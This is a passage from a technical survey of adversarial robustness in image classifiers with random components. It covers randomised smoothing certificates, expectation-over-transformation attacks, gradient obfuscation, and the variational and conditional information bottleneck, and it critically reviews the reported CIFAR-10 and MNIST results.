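where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the network's answers for image $x$, a measure of how much they vary between draws.

This second limit is loose. With a shift of 0.2, a spread of 0.5 and answers split 0.70 to 0.30, it allows a loss of 0.50, while the overlap bound allows 0.16. Even with no attack, it allows a loss of 0.46. It is informative only when the network gives nearly the same answer on every draw.

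### Keeping an encoder's distributions close together

None of these guarantees covers noise whose spread is learned and varies with the image. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) used a VAE-style encoder with a small classifier in place of the decoder. During training they attacked each image with ten steps of PGD, holding the random draw fixed throughout each attack. The loss included the usual KL term and another comparing the attacked image's distribution with the clean one's.

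Ordinary VAE training lacks the additional term. When the two spreads are equal, the term is $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so reducing it also reduces the ratio that determines the overlap bound. The term also grows when the spreads differ. Devroye and colleagues cite a general inequality that limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. For a shift of 0.2 and a spread of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the limit is 0.20, not far above the exact distance of 0.16.

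Two more terms penalise the classifier when its output with noise differs from its output without noise, one for attacked images and one for clean images. At test time the network takes 100 draws and returns the majority class, and it can decline to answer when the majority is small. Only the small classifier runs 100 times, so the extra computation is about 2%. This design addresses all four conditions, but it enforces closeness between the distributions only at the altered images that PGD finds during training. A stronger attack may find others where the distributions are far apart, so the method provides no certificate of robustness.

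Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, built a network called HyCAS, which rescales its convolutions so that none can enlarge a difference between two inputs. It also contains random filters, and masks that multiply the features by random values between 0 and 1. According to their theorem, the scores averaged over this internal noise change by at most twice as much as the image, so if the top class leads the runner-up by $m$, no change to the image with an $L_2$ size below $m/4$ can alter the prediction. This guarantee does not depend on the noise and would hold equally for a deterministic network with the same limit on how fast its scores change.

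The theorem also doesn't fully match the network. Each block can double a distance, so two blocks in a row can quadruple it. Dhar and colleagues compensate by scaling down the final scores, which shrinks the lead as well. The proof assumes that the masks are independent of the features, so it does not cover the masks in the detailed design, which are made by adding noise to attention values that the network computes from those same features.

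### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike the result of an attack.

Lecuyer and colleagues certified about 60% of images against $L_2$ changes of up to about 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of large photographs in 1,000 classes. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.5% to 68.3% on ImageNet. When the CIFAR-10 network was built for attacks of 0.3, its ordinary accuracy fell to 70.9%. Certifying an image typically took 300 draws and 42 times as long as a single prediction. These $L_2$ limits are small, since changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ change of 1.74.

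Dhar and colleagues compared HyCAS with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. With a noise spread of 0.25, they report the following certified accuracy.

| $L_2$ radius | Randomised smoothing | HyCAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 0.25 | 60.2% | 70.1% |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| 0.75 | 26.1% | 44.3% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 36.5% |

The zero for randomised smoothing comes from the number of draws. Even if all 100,000 draws agree, the winning probability can be certified only up to about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 0.95. The ImageNet baseline in the same comparison is harder to explain, because it falls from 48.7% at a radius of 0.25 to zero at 0.5, a radius well below that limit. Together with the gaps in the proof, this makes the HyCAS margins uncertain. In a breakdown by component, at a spread of 0.5 and a radius of 0.75, the noise masks account for little of the gain. The other components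 raised certified accuracy from 32.4% to 42.3%, and adding the masks last raised it to 44.3%.

### Accuracy under attack

Networks are usually more accurate under actual attacks than their certificates guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 images, averaging its gradients over 20 draws of the noise at each step. Against $L_2$ changes of 0.5, their ImageNet network was more than 60% accurate, compared with 11% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, their network roughly matched the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues against moderate $L_2$ changes but did worse against $L_\infty$ changes. With $L_\infty$ changes limited to 0.01, its accuracy was 69%, eight points lower than the adversarially trained network's. At a limit of 0.06, its accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 22% for the adversarially trained network.

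Pinot and colleagues added the noise to the image in their main experiments. With Gaussian noise of spread 0.5, on pixel values from −1 to 1, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 82.4% without an attack and 58.7% under a 20-step PGD attack with a size limit close to the usual 8/255. The attack averaged over 80 draws per step. They report 45.6% for adversarial training, but the comparison may be unreliable because the attack was probably weak. Their undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under PGD, whereas an attack of this size normally reduces such a network's accuracy to almost zero. They also expected that an attack averaging over many more draws would weaken their results.

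Dhar and colleagues report that HyCAS scores 70.1% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 57.5% for their randomised smoothing baseline. On chest X-rays, they report 86.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.5% for the best competing defence. However, they computed each adversarial example with the internal noise held fixed, then tested it on a fresh draw. An attacker who averaged over draws would probably do better, so these figures may overstate the network's robustness. HyCAS also takes about 15 times as long per image as the same network without its additions.

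Addepalli and colleagues report higher robustness than existing adversarial training methods at 8/255, even when the network must classify every image. Their network is the closest of these to a VAE, but its training also includes adversarial examples and adversarial changes to the weights, so its lead over other methods does not show how much the random features contribute.

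## What an attacker loses by not knowing the random draw

A second argument for random features, unlike the overlap argument, relies on the attacker not knowing which draws the network will use for its prediction. The attacker cannot design a change for those draws, and the change that would do the most damage under the attacker's own draws may do much less under the network's.

### The angle between the attack and the best direction

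Däubener and Fischer worked out exactly when such an attack fails, for a classifier whose scores are linear functions of the image once the random numbers are fixed. Let $m_c$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of another class $c$, computed with the draws used for the prediction, and let $g_c$ be the gradient of $m_c$ with respect to the pixels. Let $\delta$ be the attacker's change to the image, and $\alpha_c$ the angle between $\delta$ and $-g_c$, the direction that closes the gap between the two scores fastest. Provided that both sets of draws give the right label for the unaltered image, the attack fails if and only if

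$$\frac{m_c}{\|g_c\|_2 \, \cos \alpha_c} > \|\delta\|_2$$

for every wrong class $c$ whose cosine is positive. If the cosine is zero or negative, no change in that direction can produce class $c$, however large it is.

The numerator is the margin by which the correct label leads. Dividing it by the length of the gradient gives the shortest distance to the decision boundary, and dividing that distance by the cosine gives the distance in the attacker's direction. With a margin of 0.4 and a gradient of length 2, an attack in the best direction needs a change of size 0.2, while an attack with a cosine of 0.25 needs a change of size 0.8.

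Margins and gradient lengths matter for deterministic networks too, but the angle matters only because of the randomness. It grows when the gradient varies a lot between draws and when the average gradient is short. Suppose the random part of each gradient is typically three times as long as the average gradient. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the random parts of separate draws are nearly at right angles to each other, so averaging shrinks them quickly:

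| Draws the attacker averages | Cosine with the average gradient | Size of change needed, compared with perfect aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |

The number of draws used for the prediction has no such effect. When the network predicts from a single draw, its gradient points further away from the attack, which helps the defender, but is also longer, which helps the attacker. Däubener and Fischer showed that the gradient's length times the cosine of its angle to the attack has the same expected value however many draws the network uses.

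They also argue that an attacker cannot fully cancel the advantage of randomness, even with infinitely many draws, because the network's own draws still vary and the angle never reaches zero. Their result about the product weakens this claim. With enough attack draws, the expected product equals the length of the average gradient, as it does for a deterministic classifier that returns the average prediction. So in the linear case, an attacker who takes enough draws loses nothing against the average prediction, and the remaining angle affects only which individual predictions survive the attack.

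Neural networks are not linear, and Däubener and Fischer proved a weaker result for smooth curved functions. Its condition is stricter because it adds a curvature term to the denominator. An attack that meets this condition must fail, but attacks can also fail without meeting it. In a test on 100 images, the linear condition predicted robust accuracy well for small changes, but the stricter condition soon held for almost none of the images as the changes grew.

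### Tests on noisy weights, noisy inputs and dropout

Däubener and Fischer tested three pairs of networks, each with a lower-variance and a higher-variance member. Two pairs classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first pair was a Bayesian neural network (BNN) and an "infinite mixture", which also draws its weights at random but has a different training objective. The second pair added Gaussian noise to the input. The third pair classified CIFAR-10 and used dropout at test time. The main attack took a single step using a gradient averaged over 100 draws, with an $L_2$ limit of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

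| Network | Robust accuracy, 1 prediction draw | Robust accuracy, 100 prediction draws | Average gradient length | Spread of gradient entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 35.8% | 36.5% | 0.522 | 0.032 |
| Infinite mixture | 44.7% | 48.0% | 0.504 | 0.096 |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 36.2% | 35.9% | 49.0 | 1.57 |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 40.6% | 39.7% | 48.8 | 1.83 |
| Dropout, 30% | 42.6% | 42.8% | 0.071 | 0.000 |
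| Dropout, 60% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 0.060 | 0.000 |

Using more draws for prediction made little difference, except for the infinite mixture, whose accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%. Using more draws in the attack reduced the robust accuracy of every network. Five draws per step worked about as well as 100 against the network with 30% dropout, but the BNN's robust accuracy kept falling until about 100 draws.

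In each pair, the network with more variable predictions was more robust, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The infinite mixture is often so confident that the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. Däubener and Fischer found that switching to the Carlini-Wagner loss made the attack stronger against the mixture but not against the BNN, so part of the mixture's lead over the BNN came from a weak attack. The mixture did stay ahead under a 100-step PGD attack with the usual loss. The spread of the gradients rounds to zero for both dropout networks, and the more robust one also has the shorter average gradient, so it may be more robust simply because it is smoother.

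Another test used a network with random weights in its last layer, adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes). At the usual limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 48.0% when the attacker used one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

None of these comparisons includes the same network with its noise switched off, and none of the networks is a VAE or has a VAE-style encoder. The theorem covers any source of randomness, but the size of the effect in a VAE depends on how much its feature noise changes the gradient, and this can differ greatly from how much weight noise changes it.

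### Gradient obfuscation and how attackers average it away

If noisy gradients are the attacker's only difficulty, adversarial examples still exist and a better search will find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this problem obfuscated gradients and described three causes. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Random defences produce a different gradient on every draw. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

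Against random defences they used expectation over transformation (EoT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L(x, \epsilon, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(x, \epsilon_i, y).$$

The attacker takes a PGD step along this average, draws $k$ new values of $\epsilon$ and repeats. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the noise, but not the values that the network will draw later. Even with one draw per step, PGD does some averaging, because 100 steps use 100 different draws.

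EoT takes especially little compute against a VAE-style encoder, because the random draw comes after the encoder and the encoder needs to run only once per step. The attacker runs the later layers once for each of $k$ draws, averages the gradients with respect to the mean and the spread, and passes that average back through the encoder once. If the later layers are small, 100 draws take little more compute than one.

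The attacker's choice of loss also matters. Däubener and Fischer point out that the average of the losses from separate draws generally differs from the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose two draws give the correct class, "cat", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the usual logarithmic loss, a small change in the second probability affects the average of the losses nine times as much as the same change in the first, even though the attack has already succeeded on the second draw. Both changes affect the loss of the averaged probability, 0.5, equally. An attack on a network that averages its probabilities should therefore use the loss of the averaged probability.

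Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke with EoT, sets randomly chosen features in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from a single draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and wrote that an attack over many more random choices would be "computationally impossible", but EoT reduced the accuracy to 0%.

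Averaging over $k$ draws shrinks the random error in the gradient in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. By the overlap argument, noise can also make the average prediction change more slowly as the image changes. When it does, even an attacker with a perfect gradient faces a smaller slope, because averaging doesn't undo this smoothing. The averaged loss may also have bumps and flat regions where PGD gets stuck, a problem that some later attacks address by smoothing the loss. A defence that fails under EoT is weak, but one that survives may have faced an attack with too few draws, too few steps or the wrong loss.

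### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient obfuscation:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- Random search near an image finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger limit on the change does not make the attack more successful.

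None of these could happen if the gradient attack worked properly, but they do not catch every case, and random networks complicate some of them. A noisy classifier occasionally misclassifies unaltered images, so a random search with 100,000 tries will find errors that are due only to chance. Anyone running this check has to retest each candidate on fresh draws. With random networks, one can also check the attack by increasing the number of attack draws until robust accuracy stops falling.

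*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) made the random-search test more systematic for deterministic networks. It took slices of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and searched each slice with a regular grid, with random points and with PGD. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found 92% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On a network with a defence already known to obfuscate gradients, the figures were 63% and 95%.

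To use this test on a random defence, an evaluator must first fix the random draws. For a VAE-style classifier, that could mean choosing 100 values of $\epsilon$ once and reusing them for every image. The classifier would still average over the spread of $z$, unlike in mean mode, but the same image would always get the same answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a version with the draws fixed.

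### Single draws, averages and repeated tries

Whether a random classifier counts as correct on an attacked image depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 70% of single draws give the right label. A test with one draw scores the image as correct 70% of the time, while a majority vote over very many draws is correct essentially every time. If the attacker may submit the image ten times and needs only one error, the attack fails with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If all ten draws must be wrong, the attack almost always fails.

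Athalye and colleagues applied this last rule, the hardest for the attacker, to both random defences. Stochastic activation pruning had less than 10% accuracy, and random resizing had 0%. These adversarial examples fooled the networks on nearly every draw, so the randomness did not protect even single predictions.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues studied the rule that favours the attacker most, under which one error in repeated tries counts as a success. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A classifier that is right 99% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries, and a persistent attacker needs to see only the predicted label. Fixing the draws removes this weakness, because the same image then always gets the same label. In their CIFAR-10 tests of randomised smoothing,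 repeated tries pushed the random version's accuracy below that of the fixed version, even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies of the image.

Repeated attacks are less likely to succeed when the defence averages over more draws, but they can still succeed. In the earlier example, where the attack leaves 54% of the votes for the correct label, a majority vote over 100 draws is wrong about 20% of the time, so an attacker who tries ten times has a nearly 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 draws per vote, that chance falls to about 5%.

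In principle, an attacker who learns a fixed set of draws can target those values, and randomised smoothing loses its certificate, which depends on fresh samples. But in the same experiments, PGD was no more successful against fixed draws than against fresh ones once each prediction used at least five noisy copies. The robustness came from averaging over points near the image, which a fixed set of draws also does. An energy-based defence, which adds noise and then refines the image, also gave nearly identical results in its random and fixed versions.

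Secrecy matters more when each prediction relies on a single draw. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues measured 88% robust accuracy for the random version and 67% for a version that used the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising.

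Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared two versions of this defence on CIFAR-10. One draws random numbers both when it adds noise and when it removes it, and the other only when it adds noise. Both lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew all the random numbers. When the attacker knew only the noise added at the start, the version with further randomness kept a large part of its robustness and the other lost almost all of it. This pattern suggests that much of the robustness came from the attacker not knowing the draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also casts doubt on denoising as the explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the purified images were farther from the clean originals than the attacked images were.

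The difference in attack strength probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy at 89.3% on unaltered images, 69.0% under a 20-step PGD attack with one draw per step, and 56.0% with ten. An attack that leaves accuracy at 88% has barely worked, so the 67% for fixed noise is probably too high as well.

The experiment with known draws shows that secrecy protects individual predictions, but it does not measure the robustness of the average prediction. An attacker who knows the draws needs to fool only one fixed function, and the same change to the input may fail on most other draws. To test the average, an attacker would use EoT with enough draws. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell by 12 to 13 percentage points for each of four diffusion defences when the attacker went from one draw to ten. They did not show that the decline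 stops at ten.

### Attackers who see only the outputs

The case for noise is stronger against black-box attackers, who need a query for every piece of information. In a random-search attack such as Square Attack, the attacker tries a small change to the image and keeps it if the correct label's lead shrinks. If the network is random, part of the difference between the outputs before and after the change is noise, so the attacker sometimes keeps a bad change or rejects a good one.

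Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed this for Gaussian noise added to the hidden features of an already trained network. Let $\nu$ be the variance of that noise, $\tau$ the variance of the attacker's trial step, $h$ the noisy features and $L$ the attacker's loss. The noise in a comparison between two queries, relative to the signal, is then

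$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\nu}{\tau}} \; \frac{\|\nabla_h L\|_2}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2},$$

and for small steps the probability of a wrong decision is $\arctan(r)/\pi$. It is 25% when noise and signal are equally strong and about 40% when the noise is three times as strong. It can never exceed 50%, since the worst the noise can do is turn each decision into a coin toss. In a test on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratio of the two gradients rose as images moved towards being adversarial, so the same noise became more disruptive as the attack progressed.

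Averaging also works here, but it takes more queries. If the noise is three times as strong as the signal, an attacker who queries each image 100 times reduces the share of wrong decisions from 40% to about 9%. Athalye and colleagues argue that making a white-box attack take ten times as much computing does not make a defence more robust. Queries differ from computing because the company running the classifier can charge for them, limit them or check them for suspicious patterns.

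The theory also implies that this protection is narrow. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the average output unchanged, and they count an attack as successful if it changes the class with the highest average score. Every adversarial example for the original network is then also one for the noisy network. The noise makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any, and a white-box attacker could compute them on the noiseless network.

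*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack, allowed to change each pixel value by 5% of its range, had the following success rates.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.4% |
| Noise on the image | 80.5% |
| Noise on the output scores | 64.1% |
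| Random rescaling of the scores | 47.3% |
| Gradient confusion (no randomness) | 30.7% |

Noise was less effective against an attack that changes only a few pixels, which succeeded 82.9% of the time with noise on the image and 79.8% of the time against the undefended network. The comparison has no results for noise in the features.

Javeri and colleagues propose gradient confusion, a defence that alters the reported probabilities so that they imply a misleading gradient, but keeps the top class the same. They argue that averaging over queries removes random variation but leaves a fixed bias. A VAE that averages its predictions has no such bias, because the attacker's average converges on the prediction that the attack has to change. With ten-fold averaging on ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded on 36.2% of images against random rescaling and 24.0% against gradient confusion. A second adaptive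 attack reached 30.1% against gradient confusion. The ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on the same network in the main $L_\infty$ test, so neither adaptive attack seems to have been the strongest available. Since gradient confusion never changes the predicted class, it does nothing against an attacker who has the network's weights or who uses only the predicted labels.

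## Classifiers with a VAE-style encoder: the variational information bottleneck

The most direct way to give a classifier the randomness of a VAE is to keep the encoder and replace the decoder with a network that predicts a label. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) did this in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* and called the result the variational information bottleneck (VIB). The network draws $z$ as a VAE does, and a small classifier turns it into a probability for each class. Several later noisy classifiers are variants of VIB, including SE-SNN, whose training rewards large noise.

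### The loss

VIB comes from the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. Good features, on this principle, reveal a lot about the label $Y$ and little else about the image $X$, so they maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X).$$

Nobody can compute either term for a large network, so Alemi and colleagues replaced both with bounds. The average log probability that a label predictor $p(y \mid z)$ gives to the correct label is a lower bound on $I(Z;Y)$, apart from a constant. The KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, averaged over images, is an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$. Training then minimises

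$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

This is the loss of a beta-VAE with the label $y$ in place of the image $x$ in the first term.

The network is nearly deterministic when $\beta$ is zero, and a larger $\beta$ makes the features noisier, as in a beta-VAE. On MNIST, the error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01, by which point the features carried less than the 3.3 bits of information needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01, when the features carried roughly 10 to 100 bits. These values are far below the $\beta$ of 1 in an ordinary VAE because learning to predict a label can reduce the loss by much less than learning to rebuild an image. A classifier that guesses among ten digits has a loss of only 2.3 nats.

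### Why compression might help

Alemi and colleagues expected VIB to resist adversarial examples because the encoder maps each image to a distribution instead of a point, which should make it harder for small, idiosyncratic changes to affect the output. The bottleneck also encourages the network to ignore details that don't help predict the label. If adversarial changes consist of such details, the encoder should discard them.

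The weak premise is that adversarial changes consist of irrelevant detail. Suppose that the top-left pixel were slightly brighter in nearly all photographs of trucks and slightly darker in nearly all other photographs. Whether the pixel was brighter or darker would predict the label very well and take at most one bit to encode, so training a bottleneck would favour keeping that information, and an attacker could reverse it by changing the pixel slightly. Mutual information measures how much the features reveal about the image, regardless of how far the pixels have to move to change the features.

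The overlap argument has the same problem here, because the VIB loss, like the ordinary VAE loss, does not limit how far a small change to the image can move the encoder's mean.

### The first results

The MNIST network's encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and 256 latent variables. A single linear layer then produced the class scores. Alemi and colleagues averaged each prediction over 12 draws of $z$, partly to give the attacker a consistent gradient. With $\beta = 0.001$, the error on unaltered digits was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for a deterministic network.

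On the first 1,000 test images, FGSM reduced the deterministic network's accuracy to about 5% with a limit of 0.35 and about 1% with a limit of 0.5. A network trained with dropout kept about 16% and 5%. The VIB networks were more accurate than both, and their advantage generally grew with $\beta$. The Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack reduced the deterministic and dropout networks to 0% accuracy, while VIB networks kept much of theirs over a broad range of $\beta$. When the goal was to have zeros classified as ones, the attack often found no solution within the permitted number of iterations.

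This last result should have raised suspicion. The Carlini-Wagner attack sets no maximum on the change, and the failure of such an attack is among the warning signs of gradient obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues listed two years later. VIB was also surprisingly robust when $\beta$ was close to zero, with almost no compression and very little noise. Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the noise making the classifier approximately quadratic, since quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. But in their derivation the quadratic part is proportional to the variance of the noise, so it should shrink as the noise does.

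Nguyen and Choi (2017), in *Layer-wise Learning of Stochastic Neural Networks with Information Bottleneck*, ran the same attack on four kinds of network, again on 1,000 MNIST digits:

| Network | Accuracy, targeted attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0% | 0% |
| VIB | 83.7% | 93.1% |
| Random binary features, no bottleneck | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Random binary features, bottleneck at every layer | 84.2% | 96.0% |

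The network with random features and no bottleneck roughly matched VIB, so compression seems to have contributed little. The untargeted attack also worked badly, succeeding less often than the targeted attack against all three random networks. It should succeed at least as often, because it may produce any wrong label while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. It therefore missed adversarial examples that the targeted attack found.

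On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues applied VIB to features from an existing network and attacked 30 images, aiming for the label "soccer ball". The attack produced that label on only 17 images, but it changed the predicted label of all 30, so accuracy under attack was zero. However, the changes to the images had to be larger, with an average $L_2$ size of 43.3, against 6.5 for a deterministic network on the same features and 14.4 for the original network.

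### The conditional entropy bottleneck

A related design produced the boldest claims. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, replaced VIB's single prior with a separate one for each class. This conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid z) + e^{-\rho} \log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid y)}\right],$$

where a lower $\rho$ means stronger compression. The extra term penalises only information beyond what the label already implies. In the version they tested, the noise has a fixed spread of 1, and training draws each image's mean towards a learned centre for its class. Nothing stops the centres of different classes from moving apart, so the network can make the noise almost irrelevant to its decisions. Fischer and Alemi also switched the noise off at test time. Any robustness therefore had to come from the trained weights.

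On CIFAR-10, many CEB networks trained without adversarial training were more accurate under a 20-step $L_\infty$ PGD attack than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They were also more accurate on unaltered images, at about 94% to 95% compared with 87.3%. Under an $L_2$ attack, accuracy was over 80% for CEB networks, 66% for an undefended network and 45.7% for the adversarially trained network. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to the $L_2$ attack. A simpler explanation is that the attack had failed on the other networks.

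Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales features during training, from their CIFAR-10 networks. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack, so the bottleneck alone was not enough to produce the robustness.

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) argues against this suspicion. Adversarial examples computed on a weakly compressed CEB network and on the adversarially trained network worked even less well against a strongly compressed CEB network than a direct attack. The paper takes this as evidence that the gradients were not misleading. But examples computed on another network are usually less effective than a direct attack, and one of the two source networks was also a CEB network, whose gradients could have had the same fault.

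### Stronger attacks

Alemi also co-authored the re-evaluation that overturned most of these results, *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021). The team rebuilt the MNIST networks from the original code and trained ten for each setting, with different random seeds. Under FGSM, they again saw large gains over a deterministic network.

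One of those gains overstated the networks' robustness. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same solid grey. A classifier has to give identical images the same label, so its accuracy on them can be only about 10%. VIB networks scored more than 10% under FGSM at this limit, so a much stronger attack clearly existed, and FGSM could not find it by following the gradients.

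Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 0.2, restarting it from different random points and counting an image as correctly classified only if every run failed. As they added restarts, the robust accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero. Restarts have this effect when a run's success depends on where it starts. For example, if each run has a 20% chance of success, only about 1% of images are still correctly classified after 20 independent runs. Mądry and colleagues had seen no such dependence in their networks. With a smaller limit of 0.1, VIB could be less robust than the deterministic network.

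On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks had higher accuracy under the standard 20-step PGD attack than the adversarially trained network, which had 45.8%. Korshunova and colleagues therefore switched to stronger attacks. They ran AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts, and then MultiTargeted with 200 steps and ten restarts. MultiTargeted aims at each wrong class in turn.

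Every deterministic network fell to 0% accuracy, while the best CEB network kept 15.8%. However, results varied widely between CEB networks that differed only in their random seed, and Korshunova and colleagues had already excluded the training runs that collapsed to guessing. Around a test image of a truck, the best network's loss was nearly flat in places, which explains why attacks using the usual loss made so little progress.

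These attacks were strong but general, not adaptive attacks designed for bottleneck networks, so even 15.8% is an upper bound. Korshunova and colleagues called their evidence inconclusive on whether bottlenecks offer any gain over an undefended network, and suspected that an imperfect attack caused part of the variation between seeds. Any gain on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the 44% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack.

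### A problem with two features

Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem simple enough to work out by hand. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has two features. The first, $x_1$, always has the same sign as the label and a size between 0 and 10. The second, $x_2$, has the label's sign only 90% of the time and a size of at most 1.

An ideal bottleneck would transmit only the sign of $x_1$, which is one bit and predicts the label perfectly. Adding $x_2$ gives no further information. An attacker who can move $x_2$ by 1 can always give it the wrong sign, so a classifier that ignores it is safer too. Consider a classifier that outputs the sign of $x_1 + k x_2$:

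| Weight on $x_2$ ($k$) | Error, unaltered inputs | Error after moving $x_2$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 30% |

With $k = 1$, the classifier is almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs but vulnerable to attack. For example, an input with the label $+1$, $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.4$ has a score of 0.7, but lowering $x_2$ by 1 changes the score to $-0.3$.

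The VIB classifier that Korshunova and colleagues trained did not rely on $x_1$ alone, and the attack on $x_2$ worked. They suggested several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the approximations in the loss and the conflict between its two terms, but did not identify which was responsible. So VIB can fail even where the bottleneck principle favours the robust feature. In photographs, fragile details may carry information that nothing else does, and the principle itself can then favour keeping them.

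VIB did better on a second toy problem, borrowed from Tsipras and colleagues, where it was more robust than a deterministic classifier, but only in stochastic mode. One feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time. A hundred others are noisy, with a mean of 0.3 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the hundred noisy features is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker can reverse its answers by moving each feature by 0.6. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is slightly less accurate, but the same attack doesn't change its answers.

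### Stochastic mode and mean mode in VIB

The evidence on whether the noise matters at test time is mixed. Alemi and colleagues also ran their attacks in mean mode and noticed no difference on MNIST. If that is right, neither hiding the random draw from the attacker nor averaging over $z$ contributed to robustness there. Korshunova and colleagues, working from the same code, did find differences between the modes under FGSM. Since stronger attacks later reduced VIB's robust accuracy on MNIST to zero, a difference under FGSM may reflect how each mode affects the gradients more than how robust it is.

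### Attempts at repair

Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, changed what VIB learns to predict. They first trained an ordinary reference network on clean images, then trained VIB to match its numerical outputs ("soft labels") instead of the bare class. In some versions, they also replaced the Gaussian draw with a separate network that estimates mutual information. Their MNIST results include an ordinary VIB:

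| Network | FGSM, limit 0.1 | PGD, limit 0.1 | PGD, limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.0% | 87.4% | 0.4% |
| VIB | 96.5% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
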